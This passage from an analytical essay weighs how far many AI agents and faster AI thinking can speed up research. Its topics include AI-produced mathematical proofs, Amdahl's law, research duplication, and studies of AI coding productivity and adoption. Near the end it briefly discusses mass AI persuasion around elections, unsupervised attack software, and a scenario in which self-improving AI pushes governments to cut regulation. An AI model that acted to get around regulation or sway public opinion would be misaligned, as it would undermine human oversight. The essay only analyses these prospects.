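People also steered the agents. OpenAI staff gave groups different versions of the problem, some to prove and some to disprove. A smaller group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. Later, the staff used an AI tool to collect the most useful findings from each group and passed them to the others. A good research director makes decisions like these, and we don't know what the agents would have achieved without that direction.

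The experiment had no control, so it does not prove that quantity works. The model was much more capable than Astra, and OpenAI replaced it with an even better version partway through. OpenAI gives no result on the same problem for a single agent or for 10,000 copies of an older model.

Outside checks have mostly supported the result. However, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof doesn't match the proof in OpenAI's paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Clay institute said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it is not rushing its review.

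The proof uses an outside force, which the prize rules allow. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed in November to have found a singularity without such a force. They had not yet released a file of numbers that others need in order to check a key step.

### Hundreds of results from single agents

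OpenAI's next release is evidence that most open problems didn't need a swarm of agents. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company as saying that the tokens needed to find all ten results it had announced in August would cost roughly $2,000.

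The October release still involved a large quantity of problems, since OpenAI gave the model about 4,000. If each group of results corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9%. No mathematician could seriously attempt 4,000 open problems across so many fields. If the failures also took three hours each, one copy of the model would need 16 months to attempt them all, and a thousand copies could do it in half a day.

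The model may have been like a very good mathematician who has time to try every problem once. This throughput is a real advantage, but it depends on the model being able to solve a hard problem in three hours. Running a 2024 model on the same 4,000 problems would presumably have wasted money.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the number of problems tried. The mathematician Terence Tao had complained that "successes are announced and failures are not", which makes it impossible to work out a success rate. But the 9% isn't comparable with Astra's 3% on Bloom's list, because the problems were different and probably easier on average. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* adds that many but not all of the proofs had Lean versions when they came out.

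### A proof nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the spacing of the prime numbers to a formula called the zeta function, and proposed that all the important inputs that make the function zero lie on a single line.

Claude's first result on the subject, in August 2026, came from many attempts. It raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line to 67.2%. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 other copies of itself to check its work. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that none of these approaches could lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself. Anthropic described the result as Claude extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas, which is modest and probably accurate.

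Three months later Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis. Maynard may still have been right about the August approaches, since the new proof could use different ones. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that such claims appear every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. Within a day, the organisation that develops Lean and the group that supports its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. No human referee could have checked a proof that long, so checking it required a verifier that hardly ever accepts a wrong proof.

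Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof together. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that Alpöge directed the project toward a promising approach, and that Claude then went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. One of Claude's contributions, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), was to choose the length of a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

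Nobody fully understands the proof yet, so it is unclear whether it contains a great new idea. Its length isn't evidence either way, because 17 million lines could contain one deep insight and a lot of routine work, or thousands of small steps with no single insight. The second possibility would be more interesting for the question of quantity, because it would mean that a problem many people thought needed a revolutionary concept didn't need one.

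### Recombined methods

Mathematicians have often complained that AI results reuse other people's ideas. In August, experts who read OpenAI's ten results in detail told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main result for the problems in at least ten years.

This complaint is fair as a point about credit, but it is weaker than it looks as an argument about what AI can do. Human mathematicians also recombine existing methods most of the time, and Swanson's fish oil discovery was entirely recombination. Bloom and Adamczewski say that even famously difficult problems can be solved by a small change in known methods that everybody had missed. If so, a system that is very good at recombination could solve many of the problems people care about, and its lack of new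 concepts would limit it less than critics expect.

After the October release, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that one result related to the Riemann hypothesis would have won a human the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* also reports that more than two dozen winners of that medal had signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematics. These views are compatible, because a result can be brilliant by human standards and still leave people understanding no more than before.

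Tao worries more specifically that quantity might prevent new concepts. Willison quotes him as saying that even a rumour of somebody's work can now set off a massive AI effort to "flatten" the problem before the original project has matured. Martínez-Zoroa's method began in a doctoral thesis in 2021 and took years to develop. If researchers expect to be overtaken every time, they may keep promising ideas secret or stop working on them, which would leave AI systems with fewer human ideas to build on.

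### Research without a proof checker

Most research has no automatic checker like Lean. Even in mathematics, readers have to judge ordinary written proofs, and they have limited time. First Proof, a project that tests AI on problems its contributors had solved but not published, used 30 expert referees for 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Seven of the 10 problems had at least one submission that passed. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the referees would have had to write at least 200,000 reports.

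More computing would help only if another AI could do the reading, and that AI's mistakes would limit how far anyone could trust the answers. OpenAI's claim about another Millennium Prize Problem has stalled at about this stage. In October the company said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders have little basis yet for judging it.

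There is also no checker for good questions. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom cite, writes that finding the right intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them. This resembles Deutsch's view that choosing what to work on is the main part of thinking. In every case so far, a person chose the problem. OpenAI's staff picked the Millennium Prize Problems, Bloom picked the 68, and Erdős had already posed questions worth answering.

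A system could generate millions of questions in an afternoon and discard the ones that are too easy by trying to answer them. But it usually becomes clear whether a question was worth asking only after other people have used the answer, which can take decades. Judging questions is even harder in laboratory science, where checking whether an answer is correct takes an experiment.

### How to recognise a new concept

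People who argue about whether AI has new ideas rarely say what would count as one. A reasonable standard is that a new idea is a relation that somebody drew from particular cases, that wasn't in the literature, and that helps with problems it wasn't made for, so a solution to one problem is never enough by itself. The infinite layers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa qualify because they work for several different equations and other people and machines have built on them.

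AI has produced some possible new ideas, such as the chess patterns that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the disproof of Erdős's conjecture about unit distances has already inspired further work, but the company has an interest in saying so. Astra's way of counting lines in a graph is only a few months old and might or might not prove useful for other problems.

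Researchers can use models to test how much an idea helps, without waiting decades. They could take a model whose training ended before the idea appeared and give it a set of related open problems, once with a page explaining the idea and once without. If the page raises the model's success rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10, the idea helps about as much as making a hundred times as many attempts. If the page makes no difference, either the idea is useless for these problems or the model effectively had it already. OpenAI did something similar when it gave its agents the solution for fluids without viscosity, but it doesn't report a comparison group that worked without the solution.

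Bloom's list contains a good set of problems for this. Seven of the 68 are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers, such as 1, 2, 5 and 7, where no two pairs have the same sum. Bloom says a single insight could settle all seven, though this would be surprising. If an AI's solution to one of them let mathematicians or weaker models solve several others, that would be strong evidence of a new concept, even if the AI had needed 10,000 attempts.

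## What stands between more output and more impact

In most fields, a system that thinks faster speeds up only part of the work, because some of the work isn't thinking. A mathematician can test an idea at her desk, but a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. How much such delays hold AI back depends on how long they are and whether anyone can find a way around them.

### Thinking without experiments

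Kevin Kelly, who argued that intelligence has no single scale, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems. *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a post on his blog The Technium, argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every published paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain enough information. Somebody has to do experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years.

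This is a good objection to the idea that reading is the main thing missing from science. Swanson found the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome by reading, but it took a 17-week trial to find out whether fish oil helped. Kelly also argues that persistence sometimes beats intelligence, because some scientists succeed by repeating an experiment until it works. That argument is less convincing, because machines have plenty of persistence.

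One reply is that a better thinker needs fewer experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes two days. Testing them one at a time could take five and a half years. A cleverer experimenter gives each compound a different ten-digit number made of 0s and 1s, then prepares ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If only mixtures 2, 5 and 9 kill the bacterium, the compound is number 0100100010. All ten tests can run at once, so she has her answer in two days.

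A laboratory with room for 1,000 dishes would also have the answer in two days, without the trick. So either the trick or more dishes can save years of waiting here, but neither can produce the answer in one day. The trick also wouldn't work in patients, since nobody can take 500 drugs at once.

Another reply is that AI can run experiments in simulation. This works well when people know the rules and only the consequences are hard to calculate, as in chess. It works less well when people are still trying to discover the rules, as with ageing. Protein folding is somewhere in between. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, says that human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%. Biologists can now often look up a predicted shape instead of spending months measuring it. But AlphaFold's developers trained it on the results of a huge number of earlier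 experiments, in which laboratories had measured protein shapes over about fifty years.

### Amodei's five limits

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, accepts much of this, although he expects AI to transform science. He suggests asking how much more intelligence would help with a task if nothing else changed, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five factors that could limit the benefit of more intelligence in the same way.

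- *Slow processes.* Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- *Missing data.* Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Complexity.* Some systems are chaotic, so tiny differences now become large ones later and nobody can predict far ahead.
- *Human institutions.* Laws, habits and governments change slowly. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
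- *Physical law.* Nothing travels faster than light, and a computation needs a minimum amount of energy for every bit it erases.

People can easily underestimate how much complexity limits prediction. If a forecast's error doubles every day, measuring today's conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. A millionfold improvement extends it by about twenty days.

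Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back most at first and then weaken over time, except for physical law, which won't change. An AI system can't make a mouse age faster, but it might find a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. It could also help to build a bigger particle accelerator, or design clinical trials that need less time.

He is optimistic about biology in particular. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as a new kind of microscope or a way of editing genes, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks these discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. His evidence is that the same few people tend to make them, often on small budgets and years later than they could have. The gene-editing technique CRISPR, for example, uses part of a bacterial immune system. He says biologists had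 known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Scientists who have made one big discovery get better laboratories and students, which help them make another. Biologists noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in the 1980s but didn't confirm by experiment what the sequences were for until 2007, so at least some of the delay came from missing experiments. But Amodei is probably right that more good scientists would have found the answer sooner, since more of them would have studied the sequences.

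### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The same arithmetic applies to any job with a fast part and a slow part. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a share $p$ of it can go $s$ times faster. That part now takes $p/s$, while the rest still takes $1-p$. The whole job therefore goes faster by a factor of

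$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

| Share of the job that speeds up | That share goes 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Suppose the researcher who had 10,000 papers to read then has to run a trial like the fish oil one. The reading takes her 20 months and the trial about four, so the project takes two years. If copies of a model do the reading in two minutes, about 400,000 times faster, the project still takes four months because of the trial, so it is only six times faster overall.

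Amdahl's law also suggests working on the slowest part of a job next. If 90% of a job already goes 100 times faster, making that part ten times faster again raises the overall gain from 9.2 to 9.9. Doubling the speed of the other 10% instead raises it to 17. So once AI does the thinking quickly, money spent on laboratories and trials will probably speed up science more than money spent on faster thinking.

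The law assumes the steps of the job stay the same, but people can sometimes skip or replace a step. It also gives the time for only a single job. A researcher can supervise only a few trials at once, but a thousand copies of a model could supervise a thousand. Each trial would still take 17 weeks, but with enough patients, all thousand would finish together.

### When researchers duplicate one another

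Adding researchers has a drawback that making one researcher faster doesn't have, because two people may spend a year on the same idea. Economists often describe this with a research production function. If $N$ is the number of researchers, their output is

$$R = c\,N^{\lambda},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is 1, nobody duplicates anybody else's work. If it is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the output, and a thousand times as many produce about 32 times as much ($1{,}000^{0.5} \approx 31.6$).

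The result is very sensitive to the exponent $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, a thousand times as many researchers would produce about 250 times as much, but if it is 0.3, they would produce only about 8 times as much. Estimates of $\lambda$ for human researchers are rough, and the value for copies of a model could be quite different.

Duplication grows as more researchers choose from the same set of ideas. Suppose there are 1,000 promising ideas, and each researcher picks one at random. A hundred researchers will try about 95 different ideas between them, and a thousand will try about 632. Ten times as many researchers explore less than seven times as many ideas. Another tenfold increase adds only the remaining 368 or so.

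Researchers can avoid much of this duplication by coordinating. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 separate mathematics problems, so the copies could hardly duplicate one another's work. Coordinating is harder on a single problem, especially for copies of one model, which are likely to think of the same approach first. A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster remembers what she has already tried, so she duplicates little of her own work, but she spends nearly all her time waiting for experiments. Extra copies are therefore most useful when there are many separate experiments to run, while extra speed is most useful when each thought depends on the last.

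### Twice as many pull requests

These limits are easiest to see in software, because developers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. Developers usually submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit their use.

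*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

AI probably caused only part of this. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised developers' productivity by 46% on this measure. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. The researchers think these are too low because the methods attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to the date instead of to AI. The exact figure is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how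 much to use them.

Random assignment would settle this, and researchers have tried it with older tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments in which companies gave randomly chosen developers a tool that suggests code as they type. The tool raised the number of tasks they completed by 26%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

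The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so people don't seem to have met the target by splitting one change into several, which would have been the easiest way to cheat. Review was the larger problem, because the total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, leaving each with twice as many on average.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
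|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The company sped up its slowest step partly by doing less human review. So far this doesn't seem to have gone badly. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes didn't lead to an unusual number of bug fixes. But these coarse measures would miss code that works now and is hard to maintain later. If AI reviews are about as good as human ones, the company removed a bottleneck. Otherwise it may only have postponed the work of finding and fixing problems.

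The extra output also took a lot of processing. From July 2025 to April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, though some of the new spending replaced an older tool. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times over the same period. The gains seem to have been much smaller in projects from before 2022, at about 12%, than in newer ones, at 44%.

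### From lines of code to users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, from the first line of code to the user. They studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less common. The table gives the cumulative effect of three kinds of tool: those that complete code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

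| What they counted | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

So coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which every stage combines material from the stage before with human effort. A simplified version for one stage is

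$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $X$ is the amount of material, $H$ is the human effort and $Y$ is the output, all compared with their earlier levels. The $-3$ comes from their estimate of how poorly material and effort substitute for each other, and the two halves are only for illustration. If human effort stays at 1, doubling the material raises output by 21%, and no amount of material can raise it by more than 26%.

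Replacing $-3$ with $-1$ turns the formula into Amdahl's law, which would allow output to double. This limit is higher because Amdahl's law assumes people can move the time they save to the slow part of the work. A programmer can't always do that if the slow part is someone else's job.

These figures may understate the benefit, because each release could contain more features than before and the GitHub data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. To measure the effect on users, the researchers looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. MIT Sloan also reports no matching increase in downloads or user reviews.

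Either many of the new apps are poor or people haven't found the good ones yet, and we can't tell which from the data. In both cases, the limit is outside the software. People have only so many hours a day for apps, so a thousand times as many apps couldn't raise total use a thousandfold. Something similar has happened with books. Demirer and colleagues cite a study that found language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell.

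### Where the limits are weak

The limits matter much less when almost all of the work is digital. If only 0.01% of a job depends on the outside world, doing the rest 100 times faster makes the whole job 99 times faster.

An automated trading system can detect a price, place an order and receive the result within a fraction of a second, without human approval. But a trader profits from speed only by being faster than competitors. If a share is briefly one cent too cheap, whoever buys first makes the profit, and being a thousand times faster than the next buyer earns no more than being twice as fast. A trading firm can gain a lot from faster processing, but the gains stop growing once it is comfortably ahead.

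Online persuasion is digital too, and one model can talk to a million people at once. But each of them still has to spend several minutes reading, and most of the effect on their opinions fades within a year. The effect may still last long enough for an election campaign, which only needs it to last until the vote.

Software can reach users almost instantly and costs almost nothing to copy, but people still have to want to use it. A program that attacks other computers doesn't need willing users, and it usually doesn't need careful review because the attacker finds out at once whether it worked. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can skip the slow process of getting an organisation to adopt a new tool. They conclude that defenders should prepare for such attacks, and that restricting AI models would have greater drawbacks and be less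 effective.

### How fast will people adopt AI?

For most other uses, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades. Their 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology divides the process into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, individuals learn to use them, and organisations and laws change so that the products can be used well. The last stage can take an extremely long time. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

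They also warn against confusing access with use. Their original essay cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it rarely, and it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Nearly a year after ChatGPT users got access to models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% used one on a given day. These figures are old, but the distinction still matters because many people can try a tool without changing how they work.

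AI as Normal Technology argues that AI tends to speed up the wrong parts of a job. Earlier technology already sped up the easy parts, so the parts that are still slow are usually held up by regulation or something else outside the worker's control. Its essay *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* compares knowledge work to a sandwich, in which the outer layers are deciding what to do and delivering the result, and the middle is carrying out the work. AI shrinks the middle, but the essay argues that better models alone won't remove the outer layers.

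The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to become superintelligent within years, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper mainly argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones, such as hospitals choosing software to predict sepsis. While the hospitals deliberated, doctors started asking ChatGPT about their patients without waiting for approval. People can use a language model much as they would use an assistant, so they don't need to install a special system or attend a course.

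The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Such a large gap suggests that the surveys asked different questions or reached different doctors, so neither figure is very useful alone.

The two sides also disagree about how much experience AI needs. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, because safety limited how fast companies could collect experience on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours. If AI systems learned as efficiently as teenagers, they would need far less testing on roads or people. This is plausible, and it is one case where learning efficiency would directly increase a system's impact.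 But regulators would still want to see many safe miles before they let a new system control a million cars.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right about the job market of 2035, but argues that slow adoption reflects how institutions work and doesn't make the technology ordinary. It also says that social media and smartphones are better comparisons than the personal computer, and that both spread in years rather than decades.

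The software company that He and colleagues studied is a useful test because it was about as keen to adopt AI as any company could be. It still took ten months to double its output, and the gains grew as developers gained experience with the tools. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people need time to learn, though these developers needed months rather than decades. The company also let AI take over much of its code review within a year, which suggests that companies can relax safeguards quickly when no regulator requires them.

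However, the most aggressive adopters can't always set the pace. A trading firm or an attacker can act alone, and its rivals have to respond. But a drug company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, and even the keenest airline has to wait for everyone else to be ready before air traffic control can change.

AI companies are the adopters that matter most in the AI Futures Project's scenario, since a model that speeds up AI research could soon lead to a better model. These companies face little regulation, and their experiments don't have to wait for cells or patients because they run on computers, though the companies still have to wait for chips and for training runs to finish. The AI Futures Project expects the resulting systems to be able to overcome other obstacles too, for instance by persuading governments to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI system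 can't remove external limits by improving its own design, but they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself.
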